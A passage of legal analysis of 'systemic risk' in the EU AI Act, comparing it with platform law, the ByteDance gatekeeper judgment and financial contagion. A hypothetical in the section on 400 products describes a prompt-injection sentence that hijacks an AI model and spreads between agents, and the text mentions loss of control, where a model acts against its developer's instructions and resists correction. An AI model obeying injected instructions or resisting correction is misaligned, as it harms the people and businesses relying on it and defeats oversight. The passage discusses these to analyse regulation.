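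The Temu and Meta cases don't provide the missing benchmark, because dangerous toys and fraud are clearly bad without one. The AI Act has the same gap, probably a wider one, because "society as a whole" is even vaguer than "civic discourse".

### Graver content and smaller audiences

The most useful idea from platform practice comes from an independent study of disinformation and the war in Ukraine, which the Commission published in August 2023. Kutterer summarises its method in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The study first assessed qualitatively how dangerous a piece of content was in its context, then measured how many people it reached, how intensely it reached them, or both. The severity of the risk depended on the danger and the reach together.

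Under this method, the more dangerous content is, the smaller the audience with which it can become a systemic risk. A call to attack refugees in a particular town could reach the systemic level with a fairly small audience there, whereas a misleading claim about the cost of sanctions might need an audience of millions. (These examples are not from the study.) As Kutterer describes it, the method has no single audience figure above which a risk becomes systemic.

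Kutterer thinks the method can't apply directly to AI models, because the public doesn't have direct access to a model's output the way it does to posts on a platform. But Kutterer sees it as a sign of how the Commission may assess systemic risks from models.

Another problem with the transfer is that a model's user and its victim can be different people. A platform's audience is often the group at risk, as with people who see a scam or a false health claim. But if one person used a model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, a count of the people who saw the output would be one and would omit the patients harmed, who may never have used the model.

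The natural correction is to count the people the harm could reach. The method then suits the final wording of Article 3(65) rather well, because that wording has treated reach and negative effects as alternatives since March 2024. Under it, a model with few users can pose a systemic risk if the possible harm is grave enough. The voluntary Code of Practice supports this reading. Hacker and colleagues list the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk under the Code, which include "asymmetric impact" and difficulty of reversal as well as dependence on reach.

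However, the method has no legal force and can't remove a condition from the definition. If a model could cause the death of a few people in a way that could never happen on a larger scale, the gravity of the harm might make up for the small number of victims under the 2023 method. Article 3(65) would still require something that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

### Risks from a service and risks from a capability

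Platforms that assess risks under Article 34 have to consider their recommendation and other algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising systems and use of data. A risk can therefore be systemic under the Digital Services Act even if the technology behind it is as simple as infinite scrolling, which doesn't require an advanced algorithm.

The biggest obstacle to using platform practice is that Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible readings of those words:

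- **A new type of risk.** The danger must be of a kind that only the most advanced models pose. Older models can already assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers that people worry about most.
- **A higher level of risk.** The danger can exist in older models, but the most advanced ones must make it significantly more probable or more severe. If an advanced model gives someone much more help with a chemical weapon than its predecessors did, the extra risk is specific to its capabilities.
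- **Any capability that advanced models have.** The danger only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, even if ordinary models can do it too. Producing text would be enough, so false output and large-scale discrimination could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the second reading is correct. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, both of which come in degrees, and recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with capabilities. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if every model that writes text had them. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as going beyond ordinary text or image generation.

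Their conclusion is persuasive, and it limits what a provider can take from a platform's risk assessment. If a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for hours is part of a very large platform, the company has to consider the effect on users' well-being, whatever model the chatbot uses. Under the AI Act, the model's provider needs to know whether the most advanced models make people significantly more dependent than weaker ones do. They might, for instance because they are more persuasive or remember more about the user. But data on how long people use the chatbot, or how many complain, can't show whether they do unless somebody has the same data for weaker models.

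Sexualised images of real people show the difference even more clearly. They can be a serious systemic risk for a platform that spreads them, as in the Grok case. But Hacker and colleagues point to image models well short of the frontier that could already "undress" people in photographs. A provider could therefore argue that its advanced model adds little to that danger. The argument would fail if the new model made such images much easier to produce or more convincing, but the Commission would have to show that it did.

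For the same reason, a platform's assessment is an imperfect substitute for a model assessment under the presumption in recital 118 of the AI Act. It may cover the right harm but not the model's capabilities.

### Whether the platform list is closed

Under Article 34(1) of the Digital Services Act, a platform's assessment "shall include" four categories of systemic risk. Lawyers disagree about whether other risks can also be systemic. If they can, platforms could be fined for overlooking a risk that the Act doesn't name. The question might also seem to matter for the AI Act, since a provider could argue that if the platform list is closed, a harm missing from it isn't what "systemic risk" means in EU law.

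The main argument for an open list is the word "include", and Hacker and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive. Palumbo thinks the list is probably closed because of how the General Court described it in *Amazon*. When the Court explained the concept of systemic risk in paragraphs 65 to 68, it discussed only the listed categories. In several later paragraphs, it wrote of the systemic risks "referred to in Article 34(1)(a) to (d)". Palumbo accepts that these clues are indirect and regrets that the Court did not settle the matter.

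The clues are weak. Amazon had denied that marketplaces pose systemic risks, and the Court could answer by showing that they pose some of the listed ones, so it had no reason to ask whether unlisted risks exist. One would also expect a reference to the risks in points (a) to (d) under either view, just as a judge can refer to the offences in one chapter of a criminal code without implying that there are no others.

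Legal certainty is a better argument for a closed list, because a company should be able to find out what it must assess before the Commission fines it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the ordinary meaning of "include" favours an open list, and the legislators could have written "consist of". The open reading seems slightly stronger, though the practical difference is small because categories such as fundamental rights and public security are broad.

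The debate has little effect on Article 3(65) of the AI Act, because that article's list of interests ends with "the society as a whole", which can cover a harm that fits none of the others. A provider therefore can't exclude a danger by showing that the platform list in Article 34(1) omits it, even if a court eventually decides that the platform list is closed.

None of the four platform categories describes loss of control, for example, where a model acts against its developer's instructions and resists correction. The Code of Practice still treats it as one of four specified systemic risks, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The phrase "the society as a whole" would be wide enough to cover loss of control if such a model could do large-scale damage.

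The AI Act's wording is open about the type of harm but strict about its source. Environmental damage from the electricity that AI uses, one of the cases that Hacker and colleagues examine, could plausibly harm society as a whole. But a provider would still have to ask whether the damage is specific to high-impact capabilities or simply results from running many computers. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lists harms and sets few conditions on where they come from.

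### What the General Court decided about ByteDance's market impact

The main case on "significant impact on the internal market" is the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (Case T-1077/23, 2024). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, challenged the Commission's September 2023 decision to designate it as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act.

ByteDance's turnover in the EU was below the Act's €7.5 billion threshold, but its worldwide market value was above the alternative threshold of €75 billion, and TikTok was available in every member state. ByteDance accepted that the Act therefore presumed a significant impact but tried to rebut the presumption. It argued that its EU turnover was low and that most of its value came from business in China, so its market value was a poor indicator of its impact on the EU's internal market.

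The Court explained in paragraphs 87 and 88 that meeting the EU turnover threshold tends to show that a company can already make money from its users there, while meeting the market value threshold tends to show that it has the potential to do so in the near future. A company with little EU revenue can therefore have a significant impact now because of what it could earn later.

On that basis the Court rejected the argument about China. ByteDance could use value created anywhere in the world to strengthen its position in the EU. TikTok also had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, and its user numbers and revenue there were growing quickly. Together with ByteDance's market value, this showed significant potential to make money from EU users.

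ByteDance won one point. The Commission had dismissed its low EU turnover as irrelevant because meeting the market-value threshold was enough. The Court held in paragraph 92 that this was a legal error. Low turnover, combined with other evidence, could help a company show that it has only a limited presence in the internal market. The error did not change the result because ByteDance's other arguments had failed.

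ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice in Case C-627/24 P, and the Court scheduled a hearing for 12 May 2026, according to the CJEU's *Hearing* (2026). On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi issued a non-binding opinion proposing that the Court dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that the Court had asked Biondi to address only two parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal and a request from the Commission. The opinion does not cover three parts of ByteDance's case.

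The opinion mainly concerns the standard of proof and whether TikTok is an important gateway, so it may not affect how "significant impact" is interpreted. The Court of Justice does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026.

### Market weight and the risk of a model

*ByteDance* is about how much money a company can make from its users, which isn't a risk. The General Court noted in paragraph 19 that the Digital Markets Act aims to keep markets open and fair regardless of the actual, potential or presumed effects of a gatekeeper's conduct on competition, so the conduct doesn't have to be harmful. Article 3(65) of the AI Act does concern effects, because it refers to a risk's impact on the market. A small laboratory with hardly any revenue would not meet the *ByteDance* test even if its model let criminals shut down payment systems across Europe.

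Two parts of the Court's reasoning do carry over. Low revenue does not rule out a significant impact, which matters because a free model can reach thousands of businesses without earning its developer anything. The Court was also willing to look at the near future. A provider shouldn't be able to dismiss a model's reach because the model is new, if businesses are adopting it quickly. But neither point depends on *ByteDance*, since "risk" already refers to something that may happen later, and "reach" doesn't mean revenue.

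Hacker and colleagues object to the market condition because harm to human dignity or democracy may have no obvious effect on the market. A narrow reading of "Union market" covers only economic and commercial interests. They prefer a broader reading, in which the market is a legal order built partly on fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights also damages the market.

Hacker and colleagues have a sensible aim, but their broad reading leaves the market condition with almost no content, because any serious violation of rights would meet it. The drafting history supports reading the harms as a separate route, which achieves the same result more simply and lets "market" keep its ordinary economic meaning. Hacker and colleagues also connect the market condition with the financial origins of systemic risk, but the drafts suggest that the condition came from the Digital Markets Act.

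*ByteDance* may be more useful for Article 52 of the AI Act, whose wording on how a provider can contest its model's classification closely follows Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act. The shared words have the same function in both laws, and the AI Act does not define them differently, so there is a much stronger case for applying *ByteDance* to them than to "significant impact".

In paragraph 71 the General Court set a high standard of proof. The company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, and mere doubts are not enough. The Commission could argue for the same standard against a model provider. The provider could reply that the Court relied on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and that Article 52 contains only the first. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate but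 kept a high standard. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, the provider's reply will be a little stronger, because the word the two laws share will matter less.

### The user thresholds

The three digital laws use similar numbers, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Threshold | What it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million (Digital Services Act, Article 33) | Average monthly active recipients of one platform or search engine in the EU | The Commission designates the service as very large, and the strictest duties apply |
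| 45 million and 10,000 (Digital Markets Act, Article 3(2)(b)) | Monthly active end users and yearly active business users of one core platform service in the EU | The Act presumes that the service is an important gateway |
| 10,000 (AI Act, Annex XIII) | Registered business users in the EU to whom a provider has made a model available | The Act presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market, one of several criteria for a Commission decision |

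A service must meet both user thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, so one with 10,000 business users and 5 million end users does not meet the test. These thresholds belong to the gateway condition, but in *ByteDance* the Court also used TikTok's user numbers, together with ByteDance's market value, to confirm the company's impact on the market. This makes the gateway and market-impact conditions less strictly separate.

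Annex XIII of the AI Act goes further and uses the number of business users directly as evidence of market impact. It counts registered users, whereas the Digital Markets Act counts active ones, so a business that registers and tries a model only once could still count towards the 10,000 threshold. Annex XIII also mentions the number of registered end users but sets no threshold for them.

The wording of Annex XIII is more useful for interpreting Article 3(65) than the number it gives. The annex refers to a model's "high impact on the internal market due to its reach", which further supports reading "their reach" in Article 3(65) as the reach of the models. The annex also suggests that business customers are a reasonable starting point for measuring that reach.

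Counts of registered users are only a starting point, because they can be a bad guide to how many people a model affects. One business user might be a software company whose product runs in half of Europe's hospitals, while ten thousand others might be freelancers who use the model to tidy up their invoices. Hacker and colleagues describe a platform's reach as horizontal, from user to user, and a model's reach as vertical, into the services that other companies build with it. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users was made for horizontal reach.

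### One model under three laws

A hypothetical company sells access to a model called Larch. It trained Larch with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. In the EU, 14,000 businesses have registered to use Larch, and their products have a combined 60 million monthly users. The company's own chat app has 2 million. The company has an annual EU turnover of €400 million and a market value of €20 billion.

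Larch passes the 10,000 mark in Annex XIII, so the AI Act presumes that it has a high impact on the internal market. To put Larch in the regulated category, the Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria in the annex and decide that Larch's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities.

Under the Digital Markets Act, the same 14,000 businesses are not enough by themselves to trigger any of the presumptions. Even if all of them are active and the company provides a core platform service, the company has too few end users of its own, too little turnover and too low a market value.

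The 60 million people are users of other companies' products. The company's own app has far fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Digital Services Act's threshold for a very large platform. If one of its customers is a social network with 50 million monthly users in the EU, that network has to assess the risks of the features it built with Larch, but its size doesn't make the company that developed Larch a very large platform.

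If the Commission classifies Larch as a model with systemic risk, the company has to assess particular dangers, and reach alone won't determine whether any of them is a systemic risk. If employers use Larch to rank job applicants and it treats older people unfairly, the harm could affect a fundamental right across thousands of firms. But if much weaker models discriminate just as often and as badly, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(65) doesn't cover it. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and other laws may still apply.

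Suppose the company trains a successor with 3 × 10^25 operations and offers it to only 40 businesses. The reach presumption no longer applies, but the AI Act presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. It could cite its 40 customers as evidence of limited reach, but it would still have to address the harms, because those customers could include a bank, an electricity company and a firm that writes software for both.

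## Reading spread across the value chain with financial regulation

Financial regulators worry about two ways many banks can get into trouble. In contagion, one bank fails and cannot repay the others, which may then fail too. In common exposure, many banks hold the same failing asset and lose money at the same time. The words "propagated at scale across the value chain" in Article 3(65) of the AI Act fit common exposure better, because a flaw in a model can reach every product that companies build on it. Finance can therefore illustrate how a model's risk spreads, and links between products can be evidence that a risk is systemic. But the words do not require contagion, so a provider can't dismiss a risk just because it would not set off a chain of failures.

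### What makes a risk systemic in finance

A bank failure is systemic if it harms people who have nothing to do with that bank, as Broughton Micova and Calef explain. Losses to the bank's own customers aren't enough. If other banks stop lending, for example, a healthy furniture maker may be unable to pay its staff.

The ESRB's definition also goes from financial disruption to damage in the real economy. Article 3 of the EU's ESRB Regulation gives the board the job of helping to prevent or reduce such risks "so as to avoid periods of widespread financial distress".

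Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the ESRB's scientific advisers, group the sources of systemic risk in finance into five:

- **Liquidity mismatch.** Banks owe money that depositors can withdraw at once, but lend it out for years.
- **Common exposure.** Many institutions face the same risk.
- **Interconnectedness.** Institutions have financial ties, so the failure of one causes losses at others.
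- **Lack of substitutability.** A critical service has very few suppliers.
- **Leverage.** Institutions rely heavily on borrowed money, which magnifies their losses.

### Contagion among three banks

A hypothetical example with three banks shows how contagion works. Bank B has lent €20 million to Bank A, and Bank C has lent €30 million to Bank B. Each bank has some capital, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank whose losses exceed its capital is insolvent.

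Bank A loses €7 million when a property developer goes bankrupt. It has only €5 million of capital, so it fails. An administrator sells its remaining assets in a hurry, and Bank B gets back only half of what it lent Bank A. The same then happens to Bank C.

| Bank | Capital before | Loss | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €5 million | €7 million on the developer | –€2 million |
| B | €8 million | €10 million on its loan to Bank A | –€2 million |
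| C | €10 million | €15 million on its loan to Bank B | –€5 million |

Bank C fails although it never lent anything to Bank A or the developer. A €7 million loss has caused three banks with combined capital of €23 million to fail.

If Bank B had held €12 million of capital, it could have absorbed the €10 million loss and repaid Bank C in full, and the chain would have stopped. Bank A was only €2 million short, so Bank B would have lost at most €2 million if the administrator had sold Bank A's assets at full value instead of in a hurry.

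More links between banks can reduce the danger. If ten banks had each lent Bank A €2 million, each would have lost only €1 million. Broughton Micova and Calef cite theoretical work which found that a highly interconnected banking system is less prone to crisis, as long as the initial shock is not too large.

### Common exposure without contagion

Now suppose the three banks have lent each other nothing, but each holds €40 million of the same bonds. If the bonds lose 30% of their value, each bank loses €12 million and all three fail, though none of the failures causes another.

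The two mechanisms can also combine. If the bonds lose only 15%, each bank loses €6 million. Bank A fails, Bank B has €2 million of capital left and Bank C has €4 million. If Bank A's administrator then sells the bank's bonds quickly, the price may fall further. If the other banks each lose another €3 million as a result, Bank B fails too, even though it never lent Bank A any money.

Cecchetti and colleagues therefore distinguish common exposures with interconnectedness from those without. They also describe a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which many small institutions depend on one large one but not on each other. If the large institution gets into trouble, so do all the small ones. The products that companies build on a widely used AI model depend on it in a similar way.

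A common exposure doesn't harm all firms equally. When US interest rates rose sharply, the debt securities that banks held lost value, and Silicon Valley Bank failed. JP Morgan also lost money on some of its securities, but Broughton Micova and Calef explain that it made profits on its mortgages and survived.

### How regulators score banks

The EU's banking directive (2013/36/EU) requires authorities to identify banks whose failure would do the most damage. Authorities score banks on five equally weighted categories, based on a method from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Similar categories could help someone assess an AI model, although the AI Act doesn't require such a score.

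| Category | Question about a bank | Similar question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How large are its loans and other exposures? | How many people and businesses use it? |
| Interconnectedness | How much does it lend to and borrow from other financial institutions? | How many products depend on it, and do they exchange data? |
| Substitutability | Could others take over its payments and other services? | Could customers switch to another model quickly? |
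| Complexity | How hard would it be to wind up? | How hard would it be to trace a fault or withdraw the model? |
| Cross-border activity | How much business does it do abroad? | In how many member states do people use it? |

In the Basel method, a bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for a worldwide group of large banks. A bank with 4% of the total for size, 3% for interconnectedness, 5% for substitutability, 2% for complexity and 1% for cross-border activity would average 3%. Banks with the highest averages must hold extra capital.

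The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A similar score for models could therefore help estimate the severity of a risk but not its probability.

Annex XIII of the AI Act includes some of the same criteria for assessing a model, but not whether its users could replace it. This omission is significant because a fault in a product that customers can't quickly replace may do more damage than the same fault in a more popular one. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of the faulty CrowdStrike software update that brought down millions of Windows devices, each of which someone had to repair by hand.

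### One model in 400 products

Suppose 400 companies have each built a product on the same advanced model, which can read messages and carry out tasks by itself. An attacker finds a sentence that makes the model ignore its instructions and follow the attacker's instead. A hundred of the products have filters that block the sentence, and the other 300 don't.

If the attacker sends the sentence to all 400 products, 300 of them fail at about the same time. This is common exposure, so the products don't need to be connected to fail together, just as the banks with the same bonds didn't need to have lent to each other. The damage will vary, because a hijacked recipe app harms hardly anyone, while hijacked hospital software could harm thousands of patients.

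In contagion, the attacker needs to reach only one product, such as an assistant that handles invoices. The hijacked assistant puts the sentence into messages to three other companies' assistants, and each of those sends it to three more. After three rounds, the attacker controls 40 products (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The attack could also reach products built on other models if the sentence works on them.

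The remedies also differ. The provider can correct the model, which would end the common exposure and stop the contagion among products built on it, but wouldn't help hijacked products that use other models.

Cecchetti and colleagues describe the common-exposure case in finance. If many institutions rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it or a corrupt data update could make them fail simultaneously. They note that traditional stress tests, which track what banks owe each other, don't capture this risk well. Hacker and colleagues call this common exposure a "monoculture effect" and count it as a systemic risk from a single model. They put correlated failures of several models in a separate category, since these can happen when companies train different models on similar data.

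### What "propagated at scale across the value chain" describes

A shared flaw spreads down the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on the model and then to their customers. The invoice attack mostly spreads from one finished product to another. It spreads along the value chain only where one product supplies another, for example if an accounting program is built around the invoice assistant.

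"Propagated" can describe a shared flaw as well as contagion, because in both cases something passes from one place to the next. A shared flaw can spread without any of the companies along the way failing.

Harm can spread across a value chain by occurring in many products, and Article 3(65) doesn't require one harm to cause the next. A provider could try to narrow the phrase by arguing that the "negative effects" must spread, rather than the risk as a whole, so it isn't enough for the flaw to reach 300 products. This is the best textual argument for contagion, but harm that occurs in many products would satisfy that reading too.

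The definition requires a risk that can pass from a model to many of the companies or people further along the chain. Common exposure is the usual result, but the definition doesn't require it, and it isn't enough on its own. If a fire at a data centre shut down 400 products built on 400 different models, the products would have a common exposure, but no model's risk would have spread to them.

The word "can" also matters. A provider has to consider whether the flaw could reach many products, and it can't wait until it has.

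### Whether AI risks are too different from financial ones

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act departs from the financial idea of systemic risk. In finance, according to Carey, the risk comes from failures in a network of institutions and markets. Some risks from AI models are similar, but many arise from how a model interacts with society. Carey's examples include the erosion of democratic processes and the reinforcement of inequality.

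The strongest reply to Carey is that financial systemic risk can begin outside the financial system. Broughton Micova and Calef explain that the research on banking also covers external shocks, such as pandemics, elections and natural disasters. The ESRB's definition also requires potential harm to the real economy, which lies outside the financial system. The difference between internal and external risks is therefore smaller than Carey suggests.

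But Carey's conclusion is still right, because an AI model can do widespread damage without any system breaking down. A pandemic poses a systemic risk in the financial sense only if it could disrupt the financial system, but a highly persuasive model could mislead voters across Europe while every product built on it worked normally. Requiring a breakdown, as finance does, would exclude that danger, although Article 3(65) covers harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole.

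Carey also points out that providers of the most advanced models have extensive duties, while companies that build on those models have far fewer unless their systems count as high-risk. This gap creates a practical problem for any reading that requires contagion. The provider of the model in the 400 products can test whether a sentence hijacks the model, but may not know which products exchange messages. Bank supervisors can ask each bank what it owes the others, but a model provider has no such power over its customers' customers.

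### Whether the definition is too narrow

Hacker and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from finance and want the AI Act to focus more on interactions and less on the capabilities of single models. A small model embedded in critical infrastructure may be more dangerous than a much larger one that few people rely on.

They propose four criteria for a systemic risk, based on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems:

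- The harm is large in scale and scope.
- It affects society collectively in a way that exceeds the sum of the individual harms.
- It may be irreversible.
- The system is complex enough for a failure to spread in ways that people can't fully predict.

They also look beyond single models to the platforms and institutions that use them. For example, a police force might decide where to send officers using a predictive system that repeats old biases.

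One reply is that financial regulators also assess institutions one at a time. The bank score leads to extra capital requirements for individual banks, much as the AI Act puts duties on the providers of individual models. This answers only part of the criticism, because the score measures a bank's size and connections, whereas Article 3(65) starts with what a model can do.

Hacker and colleagues mostly argue for changing the Act. They accept that the capability condition applies for now, but they recommend removing it. They also accept that legislators may have good reasons to impose duties on only some models, such as sparing smaller companies. But they object that the Act builds this choice into its definition of systemic risk, which implies that other models can't pose such risks.

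That is a persuasive case for an amendment, but a risk that the capability condition excludes still falls outside Article 3(65). The four criteria are more useful for judging how severe a risk is once it meets the definition's conditions.

### What the system is

Broughton Micova and Calef used finance to ask what the "system" is in platform law. They found that even banking research rarely defines the system directly and mostly describes the institutions and their links. Many banking networks have a core of banks with many connections and a periphery with few. Core banks are often large, but their position depends on the number and size of their connections rather than on their assets.

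Applied to platforms, this approach can treat smaller organisations as important. In a map of risks to civic discourse, Broughton Micova and Calef put a media company and a political party in the core because each has links to several very large platforms. Platforms can also share a weakness if they rely on the same database to detect illegal images.

The paper also identifies limits to the comparison. The image of falling dominoes doesn't seem to apply directly to digital markets, and the paper argues that research on banking pays too little attention to small shocks that build up over time. This is a serious gap for AI, because a model that gives slightly bad advice millions of times could do great harm without any single event that looks like a crisis.

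One objection is that nobody needs to identify the system. The General Court applied the Digital Services Act's concept of systemic risk in *Amazon* without identifying a system. Article 3(65) doesn't name one either, and a provider can examine the value chain without deciding whether the chain is a system.

But the mapping method is still useful. Suppose 150 of the 400 products connect to the model through software from one small company. The provider may have registered that company as a single business user. A map of the connections would show that a fault in the company's software could reach all 150.

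### How far finance can guide the reading

The four questions about carrying a meaning from one law to another mostly count against finance:

- **Words.** The ESRB's definition says nothing about propagation or a value chain, and Article 3(65) mentions neither contagion nor interconnectedness.
- **Function.** The ESRB's definition determines what a public body watches for across the whole financial system. Article 3(65) helps determine which risks a company must assess and reduce in its own model.
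- **Purpose.** The ESRB protects financial stability, while the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Both aim to prevent widespread harm, but so do many other laws.
- **Separate definition.** The AI Act defines systemic risk for itself, so its conditions prevail.

Contagion is therefore not a necessary condition. The drafting history points the same way, because the negotiators replaced a definition that resembled the ESRB's.

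Contagion can still be an indicator. If failures in products built on a model would spread elsewhere, more people are likely to suffer and the damage will be harder to contain. The voluntary Code of Practice takes this approach. As Hacker and colleagues explain, it lists spread at scale as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, but compounding effects and high speed only as contributing characteristics. Carey notes that earlier drafts included "cascading effects" among the contributing characteristics. The Code can't bind a court, but it shows that its drafters didn't treat a cascade as essential.

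Evidence of contagion supports the view that a risk is systemic, but its absence is only weak evidence against that view, because a shared flaw can do enormous damage without contagion. A contagious risk must also still meet the definition's other conditions. If the attacker's sentence worked just as well on much weaker models and did as much harm there, the risk wouldn't be specific to high-impact capabilities, however fast it spread.

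Using finance as an illustration requires no legal justification. The example of the three banks can help a provider's staff see why the links between products matter, as long as nobody treats it as the legal test.

### When banks use the same model

A single event can be systemic in both senses if banks use AI. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The article reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB) and chair of the ESRB, said that the spread of AI makes it harder for regulators to track dangers that accumulate at many institutions at once.

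In November, the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). The study found that AI can expose financial firms to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could therefore fail at the same time.

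Suppose 50 banks use software built on the same advanced model to manage their bonds. The model misreads a government announcement and the software sells the same bonds at every bank, so the price collapses. Several banks fail and can't repay the banks they owe, and the surviving banks cut their lending to households and businesses.

For the ESRB, this is a systemic risk because a disruption in the financial system damages the real economy. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that financial authorities prepare for such events by improving "circuit breakers", which pause trading when prices move too fast, and by adjusting capital and liquidity requirements.

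Under the AI Act, the model's provider must consider whether the danger is specific to high-impact capabilities. The danger might be specific to them if banks let the model trade without supervision only because it is so capable. Once the flaw reaches the 50 banks through their software, it has already spread across the value chain. The unpaid loans between banks make the harm worse, but the definition doesn't require them. If the banks had all used an old statistical program with the same fault, the ESRB would be just as concerned, but Article 3(65) wouldn't apply.

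Cecchetti and colleagues think that current AI rules, including the AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and may not do enough to address systemic risk. Their report suggests that the ESRB's advisers don't assume the AI Act already covers the risks they study, though it isn't a legal analysis of Article 3(65).

They also describe a crisis that starts outside finance. If an AI system that controls an energy grid or telecoms network failed, it could paralyse digital payments and trading and quickly cause a financial crisis. The risk is systemic in the ESRB's sense because it could disrupt the financial system. Under the AI Act, the danger to safety and public security could make the risk systemic even if every bank kept working, provided the risk came from a model with high-impact capabilities and met the definition's other conditions.

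## Testing the readings on three risks

Developers of the most capable models already have to apply Article 3(65), and many use a voluntary Code of Practice as a guide. The Code repeats the definition's conditions and treats speed and chain reactions as optional features, but neither the Code nor the European Commission has explained the definition's hardest phrases. For three hypothetical risks, applying the AI Act's wording leads to the same answer as platform law in one case and as financial law in two, though one of the two matches with financial law is a coincidence.

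### How the Code of Practice treats systemic risk

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the Code's chapter on safety and security as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Its first appendix lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
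- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

Six other characteristics only contribute to a finding that a risk is systemic:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or appears only in the most advanced models.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is hard or impossible to reverse.
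- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Reach, speed and cascading effects are therefore all optional. A risk that develops slowly and comes from a model with few users can qualify, even if it sets off no chain reaction.

The Code also addresses two ambiguities in Article 3(65) by requiring every systemic risk to have a market impact and requiring that impact to be able to spread. This is weak evidence against reading the listed harms as a separate route that needs no market impact, because the appendix only cites Article 3(65) for each essential characteristic. The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also gives the AI Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation.

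The market condition may matter little in practice. A company that signs the Code must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It doesn't have to show that any of them affects the market.

For other risks, the company starts with the five interests in Article 3(65) and lists the risks that could be systemic. It then looks at the characteristics and sources of each one before deciding. It must draw on examples that include public mental health, non-discrimination, economic security and the environment, but it can still conclude that a risk among them isn't systemic.

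The descriptions of the four named risks help clarify the words "specific to". Cyber offence, for instance, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. Both are measured against what attackers could do before. This fits the reading that Hacker and colleagues prefer, under which advanced models must make a danger significantly more probable or more severe.

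### The Code's legal status and the Commission's guidance

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues write that following it is not conclusive evidence.

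The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that for companies that follow the Code, the Commission will focus on checking that they do so, and may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption that a company complies.

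Before the Code was final, the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* said that the Code should not define key concepts from the Act. The Code is therefore good evidence of how the Commission will check a signatory's work, but poor evidence of what Article 3(65) means.

The July 2025 guidelines don't fill the gap. They quote the definition without explaining "reach", "significant" or "value chain", and summarise systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced models and "can have a significant impact on the Union market". This summary leaves out the five interests and the value chain. Like the Code, it makes market impact a condition, but it looks like shorthand rather than a considered choice between two readings.

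The Commission's guidelines are more helpful on capabilities. A provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by demonstrating that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. A provider can't escape classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risks that the safeguards reduce. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

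The Commission explains the term most plainly in its questions and answers, which describe systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Commission adds that some models below the frontier may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter put much more weight on capabilities. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under it. They also urged the Commission to state clearly that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

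This difference exists because the Commission can designate a popular but less capable model for its impact. If the capability link is completely strict, the provider of that model might have no systemic risks to assess, which would make the designation pointless. A court might therefore relax the link for designated models. This problem doesn't arise for a model that is among the most advanced.

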